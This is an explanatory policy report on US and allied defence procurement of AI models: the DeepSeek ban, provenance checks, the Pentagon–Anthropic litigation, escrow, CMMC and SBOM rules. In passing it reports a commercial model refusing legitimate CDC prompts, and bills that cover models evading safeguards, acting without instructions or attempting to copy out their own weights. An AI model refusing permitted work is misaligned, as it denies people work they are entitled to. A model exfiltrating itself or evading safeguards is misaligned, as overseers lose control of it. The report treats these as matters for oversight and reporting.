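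Summaries of the law disagree about how far its ban extends beyond DeepSeek. The Congressional Research Service describes a ban that also covers AI companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, as does *AI Supply Chain and Security*, by the law firm Freshfields. According to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026), the law bans only DeepSeek and companies linked to its funder, and requires the secretary to *consider* restricting the wider group. Kraus is probably right, because a short summary could easily merge the ban with the instruction to consider restrictions. A contractor that wants to use GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that Hugging Face ran during its July investigation, should therefore have its lawyers check the statute and any guidance from the department.

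Freshfields notes that the ban also covers successor models and AI from companies that High Flyer supports or indirectly owns 20% of. Nobody can learn who financed a developer by inspecting its model. Freshfields expects the department to make contractors certify that they comply, with inaccurate certifications penalised under the False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the government.

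### Finding a barred model inside a product

If an American agency suspects that a program it bought to answer questions about maintenance manuals contains a DeepSeek model, the agency can check in several ways.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for an AIBOM | The base model and any models in between | Anything the contractor doesn't know or leaves out |
| Compare hashes with DeepSeek's published files | An unaltered copy | A fine-tuned or compressed copy |
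| Compare the weights themselves | A fine-tuned copy, whose weights usually stay close to the original's | A model trained only on DeepSeek's answers |
| Watch network traffic | Queries to DeepSeek's own service | Queries that another company forwards |
| Compare answers to unusual prompts | A resemblance worth investigating | A model that fine-tuning has changed a lot |

Asking the model who made it is unreliable, because models sometimes name another company whose output they trained on.

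Distillation makes it harder to trace a model to an excluded supplier. In January 2025 DeepSeek published versions of Meta's Llama that it had trained on answers from its own R1 model. A comparison of weights would link them to Llama, an American model, even though DeepSeek produced them. The agency should therefore run its own checks and also require the contractor to sign a statement of the model's full lineage. The statement won't prevent every mistake, but it gives the agency a legal claim if the contractor lied.

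### Two powers to exclude a supplier

Section 1532 names DeepSeek, but two older laws let officials exclude suppliers that Congress has not named: section 3252 of the US military code and section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA).

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| The risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or "manipulate" a product, for instance to deny its function |
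| What officials must find | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | Much the same |
| Notice | To committees of Congress, with the alternatives that officials considered | To the supplier, which normally has 30 days to reply; officials can act first if the matter is urgent |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), within 60 days |

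Section 3252 applies only to the Defense Department's national security systems. FASCSA can support a government-wide ban, though the Pentagon's 2026 order covers only its own contracts, according to a July update from the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

The government has rarely used either law. The legal-affairs site Lawfare counted one publicly reported case before 2026, from September 2025. Officials usually have simpler options. They can end a contract early, decline to renew it, or tell a main contractor not to use a particular subcontractor, as another Lawfare analysis notes. In serious cases they can also *debar* a company, which excludes it from government contracts generally.

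### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In March 2026 Anthropic became the first American company to receive a supply-chain-risk designation, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest public record of what happened.

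The Pentagon had used Anthropic's Claude Gov models since March 2025 under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" before Claude could join GenAI.mil. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

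On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. The government later conceded that no statute allowed his order.

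Hegseth signed formal designations under both laws on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March.

### The government's argument

Michael also wrote the four-page risk assessment behind the designation. He argued that the Pentagon would be running a "black box" controlled by a hostile company that might disable or alter the model during a military operation. He also cited the restrictions, Anthropic's statements to the press, and an executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation.

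Michael later said that in December 2025 Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call it in real time to ask for an exception to a restriction. A commander could not rely on a tool under that arrangement. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) similarly argued that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer was writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court.

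### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic replied that it had no technical means of doing what Michael feared. It gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it hands over a fixed set of weights and then cannot see prompts, change the model or shut it down. To update Claude, it has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and cloud providers test before use. The restrictions were purely contractual. Before the designation, Amodei had also told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use its executive had questioned.

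By August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. But agencies were still discussing work with the company on its new model, Mythos, and news reports in April said the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it.

Anthropic has the better evidence on remote shutdown, but the government's worry about restrictions has some basis. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests malice. Still, the refusals show that safeguards built for the general public can interfere with government work.

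### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August the California court set aside the section 3252 designation. Judge Rita Lin found that the law targets covert sabotage, not open disagreement over contract terms. Officials had not explained why less intrusive measures would fail, and the risk assessment came from Michael's office instead of the intelligence official the regulations specify. Lin also ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

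On 25 September the government won *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a case under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), by 2–1 in the D.C. Circuit. The majority held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports. It accepted that Anthropic might have no remote switch, but said that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". It found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. It also held that any failure to give notice was harmless, because Anthropic had since replied and lost.

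Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" appears beside words such as "sabotage" and should likewise require deception. She warned that, on the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

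The rulings apply different definitions, so they conflict less than they seem to. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. The court's point about new versions applies to every vendor that trains its own models, so excluding Anthropic shifts the Pentagon's dependence to other companies without reducing it.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree. The court had not decided by the start of December, so the Pentagon's FASCSA exclusion was still in force and its section 3252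 designation was still set aside.

Contractors have to distinguish between the two designations. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the government said in court that section 3252 would not stop a contractor from using Claude for other customers, or as a general tool for writing military software. Those assurances concerned the section 3252 designation, which is no longer in force. A contractor should get written instructions from the Pentagon before using Claude on a defence contract.

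### Losing a model at short notice

Anthropic's customers also lost access to its two most advanced models in 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force the company to withdraw them. The models returned on 1 July. Lawfare described the action in October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

A ministry that relied on the vendor's online service for such a model would have been without it for 19 days. A copy in a classified region could keep running, unless the order also covered that copy or the vendor held the key outside the region. A decision in Washington could also make an allied ministry's next update unlawful, even if the vendor wants to deliver it.

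The US government cut off access to the model in both the June withdrawal and the Pentagon dispute. A ministry that plans only for a vendor's bankruptcy or refusal would have been unprepared for either.

The deadlines set during the dispute are the best official indication of how long replacing a vendor takes, although they are orders rather than measurements. Trump and Hegseth allowed six months, and the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products off all systems within 180 days. A new vendor may need much longer, since Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months. Six months is more realistic if the replacement vendor already has clearance and a model on the same network.

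The ministry should make its own estimate. Suppose 40 applications use its model, each needs two weeks of testing with a replacement model, and four teams share the work. Testing alone would take 20 weeks, or 140 of the 180 days. The ministry would also have to rewrite prompts, repeat the fine-tuning and approve the new system.

The Senate bill from Banks and Gillibrand would give the Pentagon some warning of such problems. According to Vincent, it would require large AI contractors to report suspected incidents affecting a model's availability and to confirm at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate.

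### Four remedies and their security costs

| Remedy | Loss it covers | New security burden |
|---|---|---|
| Several vendors | One vendor refuses, fails or loses approval | More models to guard, more software to update and more outside staff to vet |
| Weights in escrow | A vendor fails or stops supplying the model | Another copy for a thief to target, outside the ministry |
| A copy held by the government | A vendor withdraws support or shuts down its service | The ministry must protect the weights and maintain the system itself |
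| Open-weight models | A vendor withdraws the model | Attackers have the same weights and can practise on them |

The Pentagon's May 2026 classified-network agreements include eight companies. Using several vendors reduces dependence only if they don't fail together. Two models hosted in the same cloud region both stop if that region goes down, and one export rule could affect every American vendor. Agents and prompts written for one model may also behave differently with another. The ministry should keep the second model installed and tested. If that model is one terabyte, this requires at least one more eight-GPU server.

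With *escrow*, an independent company holds the weights and releases them if certain events occur. The weights should be encrypted, with the key divided so that any two of the vendor, the ministry and the escrow company can restore it. This way, the escrow company can't read the weights alone, and a bankrupt vendor can't block their release. But the ministry and the escrow company could restore the key without the vendor, so the vendor has to trust the escrow company to follow the contract.

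Bankruptcy is much easier to define in the escrow contract than a dispute over permitted uses. A vendor that forbids autonomous warfare is unlikely to agree to release its weights for that purpose. The ministry would also need the serving software, settings, documentation and a licence to use them, so it should test a full restoration before relying on escrow.

A government-held copy is more useful in an emergency because it is already running. The court record in the Anthropic case shows that such a copy can work without any vendor access. The ministry needs a licence that continues after a dispute, and a key in an HSM inside its own region. However, the model will become outdated, and the ministry has to apply the access controls and egress limits that the vendor would use.

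Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that the ministry has already downloaded. The ministry can inspect, fine-tune and run it without asking anyone, subject to the model's licence, but has to do all the testing and find its own fixes. Section 1532 rules out DeepSeek's models, and possibly other Chinese models, for the Pentagon.

For the one-terabyte model, the best combination is a lasting licence for the copy in the classified region and a tested model from a second vendor. An open-weight model can cover simpler tasks such as translation if both become unavailable. Escrow makes more sense for a small supplier that might go bankrupt. For the vehicle classifier, the ministry could instead require the contractor to deliver the weights and training code. Once a year, the ministry should turn off its main model for a day and see which applications still work.

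## What procurement rules require

A careful ministry can ask an AI vendor for most of the protections described so far, but American law does not yet require the vendor to provide them.

Acts of Congress sometimes bind suppliers directly, but more often they require the Defense Department to write rules. The department then puts those rules into contracts through its procurement regulation, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). It checks contractors' security through its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program. It also issues internal instructions, which bind its own staff and usually apply to suppliers only through a contract.

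| Status in December 2026 | Examples | Effect on a supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Law that already applies | The bans on DeepSeek's models and on cloud engineers based in China | Must comply now |
| Contract rules that already apply | The DFARS security clause, CMMC self-assessments, DISA's requirements for cloud services | Must comply if the contract includes them |
| Law that orders the Pentagon to act | Sections 1512, 1513 and 6601 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 | No new duty until the Pentagon writes it into contracts |
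| Pentagon policy | The September 2026 instruction on software | Must provide what the contract passes on |
| Bills | The Banks–Gillibrand bill, S. 4656, the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 | None |
| Voluntary guidance | The 2026 SBOM elements, the G7's AIBOM elements, the draft SL5 standard | None, unless a contract adopts it |

### Sections 1512, 1513 and 6601

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) required the defense secretary to put a Pentagon-wide AI security policy into effect within 180 days of 18 December 2025, by 16 June 2026. The policy has to address model tampering, data leakage, supply-chain attacks and "model serialization attacks", which include malicious pickle files. It must also set training requirements for staff and standards for testing and monitoring AI systems.

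The secretary also had to review the department's existing practices and report to the armed services committees of both houses by 31 August 2026. The report has to assess, among other things, the risks of AI software that staff use without authorisation and of models from companies in "foreign countries of concern". *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* (2026), an August opinion article in the Washington Examiner, noted that the report was due in three weeks.

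Neither the policy nor the report appears to be public. Their absence is only weak evidence that the Pentagon missed its deadlines, because section 1512 requires it to send the report to the committees but doesn't require it to publish the report.

Section 1513 matters more to suppliers. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) orders the secretary to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for AI the department acquires. The secretary must then require contractors to follow it by amending DFARS or taking "other similar action". The framework addresses insider threats, counterfeit parts, data poisoning, tampering and theft. Its scope includes source code, model weights, training data, the methods used to develop a model and the software used to test it.

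Naming the weights could close a large gap. CMMC protects controlled unclassified information and the non-public information that a company receives or produces under a government contract. If the vendor of the one-terabyte model trained it on public and purchased text for a general market, the master copy of the weights may contain neither. The vendor could then comply fully with CMMC while deciding for itself how to protect its most valuable file.

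The strictest requirements apply to the highly capable systems that attackers are most likely to want, and should give them protection similar to that of national security systems. Below that level, the secretary must fit the rules to each contractor's work, so a company that only stores a model may face different requirements from one that trains it. The secretary must also weigh the security benefits against how much the rules would slow AI development. A vendor can therefore cite the law when it objects to an expensive control, such as shielded buildings.

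The framework applies to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI under an agreement with the department. The volunteers and small firms behind much open-source software have no such agreement. Section 1513 could require a vendor to check software such as LiteLLM before using it, but it could not require LiteLLM's developers to secure their build system.

The framework has no deadline. *CMMC for AI?* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the act required only a progress update to Congress by 16 June 2026. It adds that CMMC began with a provision in the defence act for fiscal year 2020 and took years to finalise. Congress passed that act in December 2019, and CMMC's first phase started in November 2025. At the same pace, the requirements of section 1513 would reach contracts in late 2031.

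Section 6601, one of the act's intelligence provisions, requires the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage. The guidance will not bind vendors by itself, but the Pentagon could draw on it for the section 1513 framework.

Another part of the same act may make it harder for individual agencies to go further in the meantime. It orders the Pentagon to identify and eliminate duplicative and inconsistent cybersecurity requirements, and those "unique to single contracts", according to Nextgov. This should spare contractors some pointless paperwork. But until the department has common rules for AI, an agency that wants a signed model or a list of training datasets may have to rely on one of these single-contract requirements.

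### The suspension of CMMC Phase II

CMMC's first phase relies mainly on contractors assessing themselves. Phase II, due to start on 10 November 2026, would have required contractors handling controlled unclassified information to get an assessment from an accredited outside company, as CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* (2026) explains. The Pentagon suspended Phase II on 13 July 2026.

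Its main reason was the burden on small businesses. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said that CMMC was creating "prohibitive compliance costs", according to the Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026). Davies also said there were too few assessors to complete the evaluations by November. That shortage could justify a delay, but the department also gave a task force 60 days to review the whole scheme.

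The underlying security requirements did not change. The Department of War's *About CMMC* lists what still applies:

- **Level 1** is for companies that hold only non-public contract information. They check themselves every year against 15 basic requirements.
- **Level 2** is for companies that hold controlled unclassified information. They check themselves every three years against the 110 requirements of a NIST standard, SP 800-171 Revision 2, and confirm every year that they still comply.

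Companies report the results of their self-assessments to the Pentagon, which may also assess some companies itself. A company that knowingly gives a false confirmation risks a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, but that risk does little about a company that mistakenly believes its controls work.

The DFARS security clause, 252.204-7012, also remains in force. It requires contractors to protect defence information on their networks and to report cyber incidents that affect it within 72 hours.

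On 9 September, two days before the 60 days ran out, the department was still reviewing more than 1,100 industry responses totalling over 10,000 pages. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that more than half supported the pause. Davies wanted a more dynamic scheme that depends less on assessments at a single point in time. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps in October.

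Davies is right about the weakness of single assessments, since a company could pass on Monday and install a malicious package on Tuesday. But self-assessment every three years has the same weakness and also removes the outside assessor.

The suspension doesn't cancel section 1513. Congress told the Pentagon to build on its existing security schemes, including CMMC, as far as feasible, but the department can write AI requirements into DFARS without CMMC. Checking compliance is harder, because CMMC's outside assessors were the obvious people to inspect a vendor's access controls or key storage, and the Pentagon now has no date for using them. If it writes AI rules while CMMC remains in Phase 1, it may have to rely on vendors' own statements about their weights or use its limited number of government assessors.

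Government assessors are the better choice for the most capable models. Only a few companies sell such models to the Pentagon, so it could inspect them all without waiting for a solution that also suits thousands of small manufacturers.

### Federal SBOM rules since 2021

In May 2021 President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, which made SBOMs part of federal policy after hackers had reached government networks through an update to SolarWinds' network-management software. The order led to the first list of minimum elements for an SBOM and to NIST guidance on secure software development, but it did not itself require every supplier to deliver an SBOM.

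In September 2022, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-22-18, which required agencies to obtain a statement from software producers that they followed NIST's secure development practices. Agencies could also ask for an SBOM but did not have to. A second memorandum, M-23-16, adjusted the scope and deadlines in June 2023.

President Biden's Executive Order 14144 of January 2025 would have required suppliers to send machine-readable statements with supporting evidence. President Trump removed that requirement in June 2025 with Executive Order 14306. In January 2026 the budget office replaced both of its earlier memoranda with M-26-05, which lets each agency decide what to ask for based on its own risks. A civilian agency may still require an SBOM in a contract, but no government-wide rule obliges it to.

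The Pentagon has moved in the opposite direction. In spring 2025 it announced the Software Fast Track, which aims to replace much of the slow paperwork for approving software. To get quicker approval, a supplier would have to submit SBOMs and the results of an independent assessment, and automated tools would help officials judge the risk.

The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in effect since 8 September, requires the military services and defence agencies to ensure that "an accurate SBOM" is generated and maintained for all "covered software". This software bill of materials must list commercial products, open-source components and transitive dependencies. Covered software also needs a verifiable record of how its developers built it. The instruction applies to national security systems but exempts software in research and prototype programmes until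 it goes into acquisition or operational use.

This is the clearest SBOM requirement in American defence procurement, but it binds the Pentagon's own organisations. A supplier has to deliver an SBOM if its contract requires one, and should ask the contracting office whether its product counts as covered software. If an older contract doesn't require an SBOM, Pentagon staff may have to negotiate for one, generate one from the delivered software or apply for an exception.

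The requirement that an SBOM be "accurate" will also be difficult to meet. In the tests of SBOM tools on Python source code, even the best tool missed about a third of the components. An official who accepts any file in the right format will have completed the required paperwork but may not have fulfilled the instruction's purpose.

To put their software on Pentagon networks or keep it there, vendors will also have to report critical or actively exploited vulnerabilities they discover, within a time limit that the chief information officer sets. These reports could be more useful than the SBOM in the first hours of an attack, because a list of components doesn't help against a flaw that only the vendor knows about.

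### AI-assisted development

The same instruction contains rules for developers who use AI to write software. According to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026), developers remain accountable for AI-generated code and must treat it as unverified. A person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety.

Developers may not put non-public Department of Defense code or documents into a generative AI service unless the service is hosted on the department's systems and approved for use there. For work on the department's proprietary software, the provider must also guarantee by contract that it will not use government data or prompts to train models for anyone else. Approved tools must meet the security requirements in the department's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025). Contractors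 should check these rules before their engineers use a commercial coding assistant on a department project.

Software teams also have to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. This record resembles an AIBOM but may cover much less. For the vehicle classifier, it would include the coding assistant that helped write the program, but not necessarily the model inside the product (open-vision-base) or the photographs used to fine-tune that model. An agency that wants a full AIBOM should still require one in the contract.

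### The Banks–Gillibrand bill and S. 4656

The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which Senators Banks and Gillibrand proposed in October, would give the defense secretary 180 days to issue reporting rules for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. Companies would have to disclose who can access their model weights, their security practices, and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without instructions. They would have to recertify all of this information at least every 90 days.

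The bill gives companies 72 hours to report national security incidents, such as the theft of model weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model. Vincent reports that the seven days start when the company discovers that the problem is material. A company that investigates slowly could therefore report a flaw long after first noticing it.

The 72-hour limit matches the one in the existing DFARS clause, but the bill would extend it to weights that contain no defence information. A thief could copy the one-terabyte model within hours, so the report would usually arrive too late to prevent the theft. The ministry would still learn from it that an enemy may be studying its model for weaknesses.

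The $100 million threshold would exempt small companies, but also some of the suppliers most useful to attackers. The March 2026 attacks spread through Trivy and LiteLLM, two open-source projects. A specialist contractor that fine-tunes models on military data could also fall below the threshold while holding weights that deserve more protection than those of a general-purpose model.

Gillibrand had already introduced a broader bill on 2 June, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656; U.S. Senate, 2026), which also covers how the Pentagon uses AI. It would require a senior official to approve uses such as supporting decisions on lethal targets, and would normally require the department to notify Congress at least 15 days before first deploying each category of such use.

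The two bills overlap on contractors' security. S. 4656's definition of a contractor has no $100 million threshold and includes any company that provides a frontier model to the Pentagon under an AI contract, but the secretary would decide which models count as frontier models.

S. 4656 also defines an incident to include stolen weights, poisoned training data, altered system prompts and attempts by a model to copy out its own weights. A compromise of software used to develop or secure a model counts if it could reasonably affect the version supplied to the Pentagon. Running the altered Trivy scanner on the machines that build a vendor's serving program would therefore probably have qualified, even if nobody had taken the weights.

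The October bill looks like a narrower version of the security part of S. 4656. It has a Republican sponsor and a higher threshold for companies. The broader definition of an incident would be more useful to the ministry, because an altered model can do as much harm as a stolen one.

### The defence bill for fiscal year 2027

Both proposals could become law on their own or as part of the annual defence authorisation act. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the next act on 8 December. The text was still a bill, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported unresolved differences.

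Section 234 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a pilot programme for automated tools that manage data security in AI systems. Such tools could help the Pentagon find sensitive fine-tuning documents in the wrong storage account, but a pilot does not set a general standard for suppliers. Reporting duties like those in the Senate proposals would more naturally belong in the bill's cyber provisions, so AI contractors have good reason to read those provisions closely.

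The Senate Armed Services Committee's earlier version, from June, would have ordered the secretary to develop security standards for AI agents. It also included grants to help small businesses and companies new to defence work pay for CMMC Level 2 certification. Negotiators can drop or rewrite such provisions, so a supplier should rely on the final act rather than the June summary.

### British and European rules

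The UK Ministry of Defence grades contracts by cyber risk, from Level 0 to Level 3, and sets controls for each level in Defence Standard 05-138. A contract condition, DEFCON 658, requires suppliers to meet the controls, pass them on to relevant subcontractors and report incidents. A separate directive, JSP 936, governs the ministry's own use of AI and applies to suppliers mainly through contracts.

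The British system, like CMMC, mostly concerns the security of a company's networks. Britain introduced an independent certification scheme for defence suppliers in 2025, a year before the Pentagon suspended outside assessments. A company that sells to both countries may therefore find an outside assessment worthwhile even while the Pentagon accepts self-assessments.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act regulates products sold on the EU market rather than defence contracts. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers of most software and connected hardware will have to fix vulnerabilities and keep an SBOM. Reporting duties start earlier, on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability will then have 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide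 annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The act exempts products that manufacturers develop or modify exclusively for defence or national security, and products specifically designed to process classified information. The vehicle classifier would be exempt if the contractor made it only for the ministry. A commercial serving program does not become exempt because a defence ministry also buys it.

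Defence buyers will therefore benefit indirectly, but less than they might expect. The SBOM has to cover only top-level dependencies, so it could list agent-kit and omit the LiteLLM release that agent-kit depends on. Manufacturers must show the SBOM to the authorities on request but need not give it to customers. An allied ministry that wants a complete list still has to negotiate for one.

### Binding rules and small suppliers

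The strongest argument for binding rules is Nevo's point that commercial pressure is too weak, because the buyer suffers much of the damage from a supplier's poor security. Voluntary disclosure of SBOMs has also been inconsistent. If one company spends money on protecting model weights and its competitor doesn't, the competitor can bid less and has an advantage for any contract that ignores security.

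The US Small Business Administration estimates that compliance can cost a small company about $593,800 per certification with an outside assessment and $388,600 with a self-assessment, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). Certification lasts three years, so the higher figure is about $198,000 a year. That is nearly 10% of annual defence sales for a company that sells $2 million and 0.1% for one that sells $200 million, although the larger company would have more systems to secure.

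The self-assessment estimate is still 65% of the estimate with an outside assessor, which suggests that most of the expense comes from meeting the security requirements and documenting it. The comparison is rough, because the two estimates may describe companies with different systems. The Pentagon's remedy of removing the outside assessor saves some money, but it also removes the independent evidence that the remaining spending achieved anything. The Small Business Administration also supported the suspension.

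The organisations in this debate have their own interests. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), which supports the pause, represents companies that sold the government more than $170 billion of goods and services in fiscal year 2025. The Cyber AB accredits the assessors, so it has a stake in bringing them back. Its *Response to the DoW's Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden RFI* defends CMMC as a market-based scheme and the opposite of bureaucracy, but accepts that the scheme has unnecessary costs and duplicate paperwork.

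The Pentagon should base its requirements on what each company holds. It should not give small companies a general exemption, because an attacker doesn't care how many employees a supplier has. A large vendor with frontier weights can afford outside inspection and rapid incident reports. A ten-person firm that supplies a software library should have to provide an SBOM from its build, signed releases and a contact for urgent security problems, none of which requires a six-figure certification.

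The difficult case is a small company that needs sensitive data, such as the contractor that fine-tunes the vehicle classifier. The ministry could let the contractor's engineers work inside a government-run environment, where the ministry already pays for the access controls, logs and keys. The contractor would then have much less to secure on its own network, and the ministry would keep the photographs and the finished weights. Where that is impractical, grants like those in the Senate committee's June version are better than accepting weaker protection for the same data.
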